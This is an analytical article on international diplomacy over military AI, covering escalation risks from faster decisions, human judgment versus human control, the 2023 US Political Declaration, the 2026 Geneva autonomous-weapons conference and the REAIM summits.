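# Diplomacy on military AI: decision speed, escalation and human control

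## Why faster military AI worries governments, and where they disagree

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from payroll and logistics to intelligence analysis and weapons. Governments have discussed it in several forums since 2023. The United States has sponsored a political declaration, which is a public commitment that is not legally binding. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Diplomats have also discussed the subject at the United Nations and between the United States and China. A common fear in these discussions is unintended escalation, in which a conflict grows in scale or violence though neither government chose that outcome.

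Much of the public argument is about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend actions to a commander who still decides, get less attention. Both can shorten decision time, the time people have to understand an event and choose a response.

### How speed could lead to escalation

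When aircraft approach a disputed coast, software that identifies them and proposes a response within seconds should, in principle, give the commander more time to think. But if the other side has similar software, each commander knows that the opponent could fire almost at once, and waiting to hear from the capital begins to look dangerous. Political leaders who would have spent an hour finding out whether the flight was an exercise may not hear of it until after their subordinates have fired.

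Time pressure also increases automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Britain was a US ally and treated the shooting as an accident. A rival government that lost a jet this way during a crisis might well have taken it for an attack, because it could not have inspected the American software and would have had little reason to believe an American apology.

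False alarms are also more dangerous when operators have less time or inclination to question them. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming US missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He had a few minutes to decide and was willing to doubt the warning. A faster system with a more trusting operator would have removed both safeguards.

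Governments may recognize these problems and still field the systems, with less testing than their engineers would like, because they expect their rivals to do the same. In that sense, fear of falling behind is a problem itself and also helps cause the others.

The usual diplomatic remedy is a confidence-building measure, such as a notification, an exchange of information or a hotline, that makes each side's conduct easier to understand. Officials negotiate these measures in track one talks between governments, while experts and former officials try out ideas in track two talks without committing anyone. Much of the case for worrying about faster military AI rests on reasoning and on accidents with older automation, which helps to explain why governments can expect opposite things from the same technology.

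### Does speed endanger a crisis or steady it?

The United States made the optimistic case in a November 2023 fact sheet, arguing that AI would give decision-makers better information sooner, and that the better decisions that followed "could help avoid unintended escalation". The reasoning is that leaders who cannot see what is happening tend to assume the worst, and a clearer picture might let them tell an exercise from an attack. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) quotes the fact sheet at length. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped to develop the declaration.

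Steene and Jenks add that speed itself can make a system safer. For example, automated monitoring on a space-launch vehicle can detect a failure and trigger self-destruction much faster than a person watching a console. The example is fair, but no opponent reacts when a failing rocket is destroyed. In a crisis between two armed forces, the other side's response to a fast action is part of the risk.

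China emphasized the dangers in its December 2021 position paper on the military use of AI, warning that the technology could deepen strategic miscalculation, damage trust and escalate conflicts. It urged states, and major powers above all, to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. Most other governments have accepted some version of China's warning. In 2024 the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, approved a draft resolution that listed miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict among the possible risks, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted for it, so the US government at that point held both that AI might help prevent escalation and that it might cause it.

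Russia comes closest to rejecting the warning. According to the machine-generated transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks of military AI and argued that AI in weapons can reduce errors and miscalculation. But when the committee voted separately on one of the paragraphs that Russia had criticised for focusing on risk, 150 states supported it, none opposed and 8 abstained.

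The Dutch government has tried to combine the two views. In *Other Disarmament Measures and International Security*, its delegation told the committee that AI can prevent wars in the right hands and do the opposite in the wrong ones. This may overstate the importance of who uses AI, since two responsible governments could still frighten each other if both used the time it saved them to act sooner. The American argument works if commanders spend that time checking, and if the information is correct. None of these statements offers evidence about which use of the time is more likely.

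### Human judgment or human control

Governments use two rival terms for the role people should keep in fast decisions. The US term comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but, as Steene and Jenks explain, senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, with specified exceptions.

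In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, the US government explained that the "appropriate" level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. A commander can exercise it by deciding where, when and why to use a system that then picks its own targets. This reading is attractive for weapons such as a ship's missile defences, because a crew that had to approve each shot might lose the ship. Critics think the standard is so flexible that almost any weapon could meet it.

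The directive is also only department policy, so a later secretary can rewrite it without Congress. The US government still presented it as a point of pride in November 2025. Its delegation told the First Committee in an *Explanation of vote* that the Department of War (the current administration's name for the Pentagon) was the first military to issue a policy on autonomy in weapons.

Those who want a stricter rule usually ask for human control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, called on states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. In 2024, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit weapons that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with humanitarian law (Klare and Liang, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*,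 2024).

In its 2021 paper, China also called on states to keep weapons under human control, ensure that people can halt them at any time, and treat human beings as ultimately responsible. Taken alone, that is stricter than the American standard. But in a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, China defined unacceptable weapons narrowly: lethal systems that act with no human intervention throughout their task, that nobody can stop once they have started, that kill indiscriminately, and that learn beyond what their makers expect. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not switch off, so the prohibition China has proposed would rule out very little.

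In September 2026 the expert group on autonomous weapons in Geneva agreed on a text with concessions to both camps. According to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, the text says states should operate such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets, duration and area of use, and be able to stop them where feasible. States should also guard against automation bias, and they cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. The group's definition excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and the moment. It therefore appears to leave out most decision-support systems, including those that hurry a commander into choosing.

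The group agreed on wording about control and judgment without settling what it requires. According to UN Transcripts, Türkiye's delegate said for the record that these references set no new legal standard and do not demand constant direct control of a weapon. The ICRC complained that the group had only restated general principles and had not agreed on what to prohibit.

Even governments that agree humans should control decisions on nuclear use can disagree over wording. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each committed to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to those decisions. Yet in December 2025 all three voted against a General Assembly resolution that demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. According to the United Nations record, the resolution passed by 118 votes to 9,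 with 44 abstentions, and Russia and North Korea also voted against it. The resolution covered whole communications networks as well as the decision to launch, so a vote against it is not evidence that a government wants machines to make that decision.

### The General Assembly's votes on military AI

The General Assembly decides by majority, and its resolutions on such matters are not binding. The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored its two resolutions on military AI as a whole, which contain no rules for weapons. In 2024, the Assembly encouraged states to address the opportunities and risks and asked the Secretary-General for a report (resolution 79/239). In December 2025, it arranged three days of informal discussion in Geneva (resolution 80/58). Secretariat officials estimated the extra cost of that meeting at under $80,000.

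In 2024 the First Committee approved the text by 165 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed and 6 states abstaining. A year later the Assembly adopted the follow-up by 167 votes to 5. The United States changed sides and voted no, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The American delegation said that the Trump administration would reject any UN effort to assert control over AI. It said the resolution risked being a first step towards a global regime with central control over both a critical technology and American "warfighters", and that such a regime would violate sovereignty and stifle innovation. It still welcomed talks outside the UN. The proposed discussion would last only three days, but the US objected to where it might lead. The Dutch delegate told the committee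 that the sponsors presumed no fixed endpoint, which would hardly reassure a government that wants no UN rules at all.

Russia voted the same way for nearly opposite reasons. Its delegate accepted the UN as a place to discuss military AI and suggested the Disarmament Commission, where the talks would cost nothing extra. But the delegate complained that the sponsors were promoting a Western idea of "responsible use", with criteria such as "human-centred" and "trustworthy" that humanitarian law does not contain. Russia also objected to the endorsement of the REAIM summits, which it called non-inclusive, and to the place given to human rights law and non-governmental organisations.

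India voted for the resolution but abstained on two paragraphs because it holds that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and does not accept human rights obligations there, whether or not the weapons use AI (India, 2025). Iran abstained on the whole text, partly because it suspected that talk of "responsible" use would help keep the technology in a few hands.

China did not oppose the resolution in either year. This is consistent with its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which supported discussing AI governance within the UN. Not opposing the resolutions was also easy for China, because neither would have constrained its armed forces.

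UN members discussed military AI in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the meeting as the first of its kind under UN auspices. The vote that drew most attention that autumn was on a narrower subject, autonomous weapons. On 29 October the First Committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. Stop Killer Robots reports that the equivalent 2025 resolution received 156 votes in favour. It referred more cautiously to work "with a view to future negotiations".

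### The 2026 conference on autonomous weapons

The negotiations would have to take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. Its members regulate weapons one type at a time, through protocols that bind only the states that join them. They take decisions by consensus, so a single objection is enough to stop one. When they met in Geneva for their seventh review conference, from 16 November 2026, they had several proposals for what the expert group should do next. The Japanese account sets them beside the decision the conference adopted:

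| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Draft in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of unsettled legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

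The draft for a protocol by 2028 came from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's main committees, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that states can revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice change, and can apply it at once, without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. But a state can drop a voluntary rule as quickly as it adopted it, and would be most tempted to do so in a war.

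Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama replied, in effect, that states had talked long enough and should settle the remaining questions in a negotiation. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Guterres, in a video message, urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions. The ICRC wanted a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. Supporters of a treaty can point to 1995, when the convention's members banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in war.

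The conference could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and its final document does not name the states that objected. The fullest account of the closed-door bargaining is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). According to Løvold, who favours a treaty, the majority made repeated concessions during the last night. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts, and then an instrument of unspecified legal force. Russia still refused the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept it. By 3:30 in the morning, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. The broadcaster CNA, in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), also attributed the weaker result to opposition from large arms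 producers such as the United States and Russia.

The mandate that members adopted still goes further than the 2023 one, which only allowed the expert group to collect "elements" for a possible instrument. The group must now write the instrument itself, by consensus, and recommend in its 2028 report what legal form it should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. Until then, both the US and pro-treaty positions remain possible outcomes.

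China's position on a treaty lies somewhere between the two. Its diplomats have said they could support a binding instrument on fully autonomous weapons when conditions are ripe. That sets no date, and because China defines such weapons narrowly, it would commit China to few limits. India has also been cautious, joining Israel, Russia and the United States in opposing overly restrictive language at the expert group's August 2024 session, according to Klare and Liang.

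Some supporters of a treaty now want to negotiate elsewhere, where no single state could block them. 日本時事新聞 gives the main argument against this from a Japanese point of view. If the United States, China, Russia and North Korea stayed out, a treaty would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons untouched. The argument is strongest on escalation, because a crisis between major powers depends on how those powers behave. But as long as other governments accept the argument, it gives those same few states a veto over everyone else's rules. The expert group next meets on 1 March 2027.

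## The US Political Declaration of 2023

On 16 February 2023, at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, the US State Department launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It contained twelve measures and was a predecessor of the non-binding document that the United States proposed in Geneva in November 2026. Bonnie Jenkins, then under secretary of state for arms control, told the summit that the United States approached military AI "from the perspective of responsible speed". She meant that attempts to benefit from AI had to go together with safe and lawful behaviour.

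The United States had announced no other endorsers of its declaration by late October 2023, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an account in the *American Journal of International Law*. American diplomats revised the wording in talks with other governments, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first endorsements, just over 30, on 1 November. The final text, of 9 November, has ten measures. By 13 November, 45 countries were participating, according to Wang in *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join, not China*. The State Department's list of 27 November 2024 had 58, according to Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*.

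China and Russia were not among the endorsers that the U.S. State Department (2023) named on 13 November, and neither has joined since, although some online trackers wrongly list China. Russia was not invited to the summit where the United States launched the declaration, and it regards "responsible use" as a Western idea. China prefers to discuss AI governance within the UN. Depp (2024) pointed out in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* that India, Pakistan and Israel had not joined by March 2024 either. A crisis over Taiwan or Kashmir would therefore involve at least one nuclear-armed government that has not endorsed the declaration.

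### What the ten measures could do in a crisis

The November text, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, applies to all "military AI capabilities". Steene and Jenks take this to include payroll software and decision-support systems as well as weapons. This scope is wider than that of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, but it means the same wording has to apply to both a payroll program and a missile battery. Six of the ten measures rely on the word "appropriate" or "appropriately".

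Three measures on law and oversight say that armed forces should adopt the declaration's principles, take steps such as legal reviews, and have senior officials oversee systems whose failure or misuse could have grave consequences. An official could use that power to reject air-defence software that recommends firing before anyone has tried to contact the aircraft by radio. But Steene and Jenks note that the oversight measure covers development and deployment and leaves use to other measures, so it gives the official no role once aircraft are approaching the coast. Legal review has a different weakness, because an attack that complies with the law of armed conflict can still start a war.

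The measures on personnel call for "appropriate care" and for training that helps people understand a system's limits and resist automation bias. Training that covered how the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile might have helped the Patriot crew that shot down the British jet, but it would not have given them more time.

Another group of measures concerns how engineers build and test systems. Each system should have "explicit, well-defined uses" and undergo rigorous testing for those uses throughout its life. Steene and Jenks explain that a vaguely defined use makes unintended functions and results more likely, and that testing should be stricter where failure would be worse. In a crisis, this should discourage a commander from choosing targets with software that engineers tested only for tracking ships. However, engineers cannot test their software against a rival's secret software,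 and the interaction between the two may cause the trouble.

The same group includes a measure on unintended bias, which Steene and Jenks illustrate with software for screening promotions, and one on audits. Under the audit measure, a country's own "relevant defense personnel" should be able to examine a system's data, design and documentation. Steene and Jenks say explicitly that the drafters did not mean to open this material to anyone outside that country's defence establishment. They do not say why, but the obvious reason is secrecy, since a rival who understood how a system identifies targets could learn to deceive it. The restriction probably made the declaration easier to endorse. It also means that an audit can reassure a country's own generals about their software but not a rival government.

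The last measure calls for safeguards against failure, such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows "unintended behavior". In a fast crisis this could matter more than the other nine measures, if a person or an automatic cut-off detects the fault in time. But two armed forces can also escalate when their systems work exactly as intended and react quickly to each other's moves. Neither operator then has a clear reason to switch anything off. Steene and Jenks observe that lawful conduct can also have unintended consequences, which leaves some room for a wider reading of the measure. A government could count a rival's panicked response among those consequences, though the declaration does not require it to.

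### What the declaration leaves out

DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new responsible AI declaration* (2024) quotes a State Department summary that gives reducing the "risks of inadvertent conflict and escalation" as one aim of the declaration. Yet the word "escalation" does not appear in the November text. No measure limits how fast a system may act, requires a pause before a strike or sets up a way for governments to talk during a crisis. The last omission is less surprising, since endorsers such as Britain and Japan have little need for a new hotline to Washington.

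The February version had gone further on human control. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists its twelve measures, and a comparison with the November text shows several changes that bear on a crisis:

| Subject | February 2023 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on their use | No mention |
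| Human judgment | Care "including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Care, without the phrase on judgment |
| Automation bias | No mention | Training should reduce the risk |
| Switching systems off | Designers should build in the ability | One example of an appropriate safeguard |
| Audits | Auditable, with no auditor named | Transparent to a state's own defence staff, who can audit |
| Exports | States should discuss how to apply the practices to exports | No mention |

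The declaration went from twelve measures to ten because it dropped the nuclear measure and moved the promise of further discussions to a separate list of commitments. Depp considered every change except the nuclear one either an improvement or very minor. That assessment seems right for automation bias but too generous elsewhere. The phrase about human judgment came from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which still applies to American forces but which the other endorsers never promised to follow.

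The official reason for dropping the nuclear clause was vague. Su and colleagues, citing Jenkins's remarks at the November launch, report that consultations with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". Depp gives a more specific reason, that many signatories feared they would appear to legitimize nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the same explanation in its 2025 yearbook, but it cites Depp and so is not independent confirmation.

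The deletion changed little for the nuclear-armed endorsers. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same promise in a joint paper in 2022, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower statement in November 2024. But Washington lost a chance to have dozens of other governments support the principle. As Su and colleagues note, the 2022 paper also described procedures to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action in a crisis". Neither version of the declaration included this promise. A similar sentence, applied to conventional forces, would have addressed decision time directly.

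### The meetings of endorsing states

The endorsers held their first plenary meeting in College Park, Maryland, on 19–20 March 2024. Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 161 participants from 60 countries. GovConExec's *US, 4 Other Countries to Lead Work on Global Military AI Guardrails* reports that 46 of these countries had endorsed the declaration and 14 came as observers.

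The delegates chose Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States to lead three working groups. According to SIPRI, one group covered testing and human override, another covered training and documentation, and the third covered legal review, senior oversight and bias. None was about escalation. Breaking Defense reported that American officials also wanted smaller meetings between the plenaries, including wargames. Wargames could have been useful here, because players can safely find out how two fast systems react to each other.

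In October 2024 the endorsers presented their work at a side event at the UN. The plenary was due to reconvene in 2025, but there is no public record that it did. The published accounts of the 2024 meetings describe topics and plans, but no weapon or procedure that any government changed as a result.

The Trump administration has not announced that it is leaving the declaration, but it has done little in public to support it. When the United States explained its vote against the 2025 UN resolution, it called itself the "gold standard" for the use of AI and said it welcomed talks outside the UN, but it did not mention the declaration, the obvious example of such talks. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that António Guterres included the declaration among existing state-led initiatives in a June 2025 report. The declaration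 therefore remains on the diplomatic record, but it apparently has no active sponsor.

### The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a six-page memo to senior commanders and officials. Hegseth called military AI a race and concluded that "speed wins". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, which usually means how reliably an AI system does what people want.

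The speed the memo calls for is mostly speed of adoption. The department must be able to field the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Officials must measure how quickly projects deploy AI and report the results every month. Hegseth also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must remove blockers, and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the declaration is a statute. The memo mentions neither, and it does not specify which tests the board should waive.

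Frequent updates are reasonable in that a new model may make fewer mistakes than one that is a year old, but they leave less time for the rigorous testing that the declaration calls for, and for training operators to understand a system's limits. Operators who have learned where one model fails may have to start again with the next. The memo also directs the department to give leading models to three million military and civilian personnel, which is hard to reconcile with "explicit, well-defined uses". This does not prove that the United States has broken the declaration, which leaves each government to decide how much testing is appropriate, but it shows that a government can move a long way from the declaration's spirit without renouncing it.

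Some of the memo's projects could also speed up decisions in combat. One would develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it). Another would replace "static postures" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memo does not explain who should be able to interpret the results. If a rival cannot interpret them, quickly changing military pressure could look like preparation for an attack, but Hegseth did not discuss unintended escalation.

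In a memo on 5 June, President Trump reinforced the policy by telling the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. He also acknowledged that autonomous weapons need oversight, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Trump ordered an update of the autonomous weapons directive and barred companies from disabling models that the government has deployed. That ban does not contradict the declaration, which concerns a state's ability to switch off its own systems. But the update could change the standard of human judgment that the American position has been based on since 2012.

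### Is a voluntary text too weak?

Critics predicted this kind of problem on the day of the launch. In the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), Michael Klare argued that any state, including the United States, could endorse the principles and then violate them with impunity. His colleague Shannon Bugos attributed the American proposal to pressure in Geneva for a binding ban on autonomous weapons. An official of Stop Killer Robots called the declaration an attempt to undermine efforts to reach a treaty.

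Austria's conduct is evidence against that last charge. It agreed to help lead the declaration's working groups in 2024 while sponsoring UN resolutions on autonomous weapons, and in 2026 it was still calling for a binding protocol. The declaration may still have given governments that do not want a treaty something else to support.

Compliance with the declaration is harder to verify. Endorsers promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but the text sets no deadline or format and provides for no inspection. A rival would learn very little from Washington's endorsement about whether American software was about to recommend a strike. Even a short public account of how a government tests its systems, and who can stop them, would do more to calm a crisis.

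The best argument for the declaration is how quickly it spread. It went from no outside endorsers to more than 50 states within a few months of its revision, while the expert group in Geneva, which began work in 2017, still hasn't finished an instrument. Voluntary practices can also cover payroll, intelligence and command software that a weapons treaty is unlikely to cover. Armed forces that train together have a practical reason to adopt similar rules, since allies may refuse to operate alongside systems they consider unsafe.

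Governments joined quickly partly because joining required little of them. Depp, who supports the declaration, concedes that talks limited to governments that already agree only record an existing norm. He wanted the United States to recruit undecided governments in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia, and to pursue the nuclear promise separately with China and Russia. That would take sustained diplomacy, which the Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting to lead. The other endorsers could still hold the annual conference without the United States, since the 2024 plan was for them to take turns hosting it and nothing in the declaration prevents them from doing so.

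## The REAIM summits in The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The REAIM summits have continued without American sponsorship because the United States never ran them. The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first, in The Hague on 15–16 February 2023. South Korea hosted the second in Seoul on 9–10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain as co-hosts. Spain hosted the third in A Coruña on 4–5 February 2026. Companies, researchers and campaigners attend alongside diplomats and defence officials. About 2,000 people came to The Hague, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023). Each summit has ended with a non-binding text for governments to endorse.

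The summits are also among the few places where Chinese and American officials discuss the governance of military AI with other governments, according to Carnegie Council's *From Principles to Action* (2024). The organisers left Russia out of the Seoul summit because of its invasion of Ukraine, DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024) reports. Russia was also not invited to The Hague, a year after the full-scale invasion began, presumably for the same reason. Few European governments would have wanted to discuss responsible warfare with Russia at that point. But excluding Russia kept one of the two largest nuclear powers out of talks on escalation, and gave it grounds to tell the UN in 2025 that the summits were not inclusive.

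### How the three texts differ

The summit in The Hague produced the REAIM Call to Action, the Seoul summit produced the 2024 REAIM Blueprint for Action, and the A Coruña summit produced the REAIM Pathways to Action. The numbers below refer to points in each text.

| Subject | Call to Action (2023) | Blueprint for Action (2024) | Pathways to Action (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Late adoption may bring military disadvantage; premature adoption may cause inadvertent harm (8) | Work on responsible AI should not hamper research and innovation (12) | "More timely" decisions are a possible benefit (1); AI may advance faster than methods of checking it (11) |
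| Escalation | Unintended escalation is a worldwide concern (preamble) | Risks include arms races, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict (3) | Risks include miscalculation, loss of control and escalation (1); states should consider crisis-communication arrangements (23) |
| Human role | Humans remain responsible (6); oversight must allow for people's limited time and capacity (12) | Human involvement, including measures on both judgment and control over the use of force (9) | Decision-support systems should not replace human judgment (12) |
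| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on their use (5) | No mention |

In The Hague, governments came close to describing the race to adopt military AI when they accepted that a country may suffer if it adopts AI too late and may cause harm if it does so before enough research and testing. They offered no way to tell which mistake a country is about to make. A general who fears a rival will usually worry more about being late. The only remedy in point 8 is for states to exchange more lessons about reducing risk.

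The Call to Action is also the only one of the three texts to acknowledge that people may have too little time. Its endorsers wanted human oversight that took account of "constraints in time and capacities". A government could take this as a reason to slow a system down until its operators can follow it, or conclude that people are too slow and should supervise from further away. The 2026 Pathways mention training and fatigue among the factors that should determine how much people do, but not the time they have.

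The wording on escalation became more detailed in Seoul. The Blueprint's endorsers recognised that danger can come from how AI interacts with regional conflicts, as well as from design flaws and misuse. This includes the case where two systems work as intended and still make a crisis worse, which the American declaration mostly leaves out.

In A Coruña, governments added practical measures against unintended escalation. Point 23 recommends voluntary confidence-building measures, including joint exercises, visits to facilities and "crisis-communication arrangements to reduce risks of potential unintended escalation". The American declaration contains nothing like these crisis-communication arrangements. But endorsers need only consider them, and the text does not specify who would answer a call or how quickly. If air defences on both sides of a disputed coast can fire within seconds, a hotline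 will help only if the two governments have also agreed to make their systems hold fire long enough to use it.

The Pathways were also the first of the texts to set a standard for decision-support systems, which the Blueprint had only listed among the uses that deserve attention. A commander who approves each recommendation after a few seconds meets the standard on paper, because the system has not strictly replaced the commander. Afina (2026) reports in *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* that some participants in the talks before A Coruña asked whether "pressing a button" could count as meaningful human involvement. Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), attended all five regional consultations that the organisers held in 2025. The Pathways do not settle the question, and require only that human involvement be "appropriate", given the context,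 the task and the risks.

The Blueprint referred to both human judgment and human control over the use of force. The Pathways omitted the reference to human control, which brought the text closer to the Pentagon's vocabulary. The United States nonetheless endorsed the Blueprint but not the Pathways.

### The missing nuclear clause and the Global Commission

The Blueprint's nuclear clause repeated a promise that the United States had dropped from its own declaration ten months earlier. The drafters added that the clause was "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", probably to reassure governments that want to abolish them. But Afina reports that several Latin American and Caribbean states said during the consultations that such language could legitimize nuclear weapons. Their objection makes Depp's similar explanation for the American deletion more credible.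 Representatives of some other regions, by contrast, thought that AI and nuclear weapons would be an easy subject for informal talks.

After the summit in The Hague, the Netherlands set up the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, an expert body with members from several disciplines, and gave it two years to make recommendations. Its report, *Responsible by Design*, came out in September 2025 and went much further than the summits had. Among other things, it called for a legally binding agreement to keep decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons under human control.

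*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), by Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a Singapore research institute, compares the Commission's five core recommendations with the Pathways. Harjani and Liu found that the Pathways include two of the five, which are to base military AI on ethics and international law and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible. Governments left out the nuclear agreement, a permanent mechanism for dialogue and a central network of experts. They agreed to promote regional centres and directories of contacts, which could do some of the network's work. The lack of a permanent mechanism may matter more, since a crisis would probably require talks before the next summit.

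Harjani and Liu were not surprised by the nuclear omission, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. They note that every such state voted against or abstained on the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI and nuclear command. This explains why a binding treaty had no chance. It explains less well why the drafters dropped a non-binding clause, since Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States had all reportedly endorsed the Blueprint, which included it. The Latin American objections may have been at least as important. If the drafters removed the clause to meet them, though, they gained little, because Chile, Ecuador and Panama were the only Latin American governments to endorse the result.

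### Who endorsed the texts and who did not

In 2023, 57 states, including China and the United States, agreed to the Call to Action. In Seoul, 61 of the 96 countries present endorsed the Blueprint, but China, India and Israel did not, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). About 30 governments declined in all.

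China has not publicly explained its change of position. Its embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to journalists (Fortune, 2024). The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the delegation had presented China's principles, such as prudence and support for multilateralism, but did not mention the Blueprint (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Regular Press Conference*, 2024). A disagreement about the dangers seems unlikely, because Ma Shengkun, who led the delegation, had urged the major powers to avoid miscalculation and prevent an arms race (Global Times, *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit*, 2024), and the Blueprint lists both among its risks.

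Outside analysts have had to infer China's motives. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada suggests that China prefers UN frameworks to ones it sees as dominated by the West. This fits China's conduct elsewhere but doesn't explain why it gave its endorsement in 2023. China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative between the two summits, and may have had less interest in other governments' principles after that. The nuclear clause, which was new in 2024, could also have been an obstacle, although Xi agreed to a narrower statement with Biden two months later. The foundation also mentions a suspicion that Beijing wanted to avoid limits on its ability to compete with the United States, which was already restricting its access to advanced chips. This explanation fits less well, because the Blueprint is not binding and its endorsers agreed that it should not hamper research.

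Support fell more sharply in A Coruña. In the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) writes that only 35 of the 85 countries present signed on the final day, and that the United States and China did not. Three weeks later, the number was 40. The list in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* has since grown to 45 countries, well over half of them European.

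The late additions suggest that paperwork was part of the problem. Governments told the 2025 consultations that an endorsement can need clearance from several ministries, and a few said they had first seen the Blueprint at the Seoul summit. Some had no national policy on military AI and did not want to endorse an international text before they had one. Even with the late additions, the Pathways have 16 fewer endorsers than the Blueprint.

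Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about the future of their relationship, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the fear at the time that the United States might annex Greenland. Governments that depended on both Washington and Europe had a reason to wait. Afina, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some countries were also uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies.

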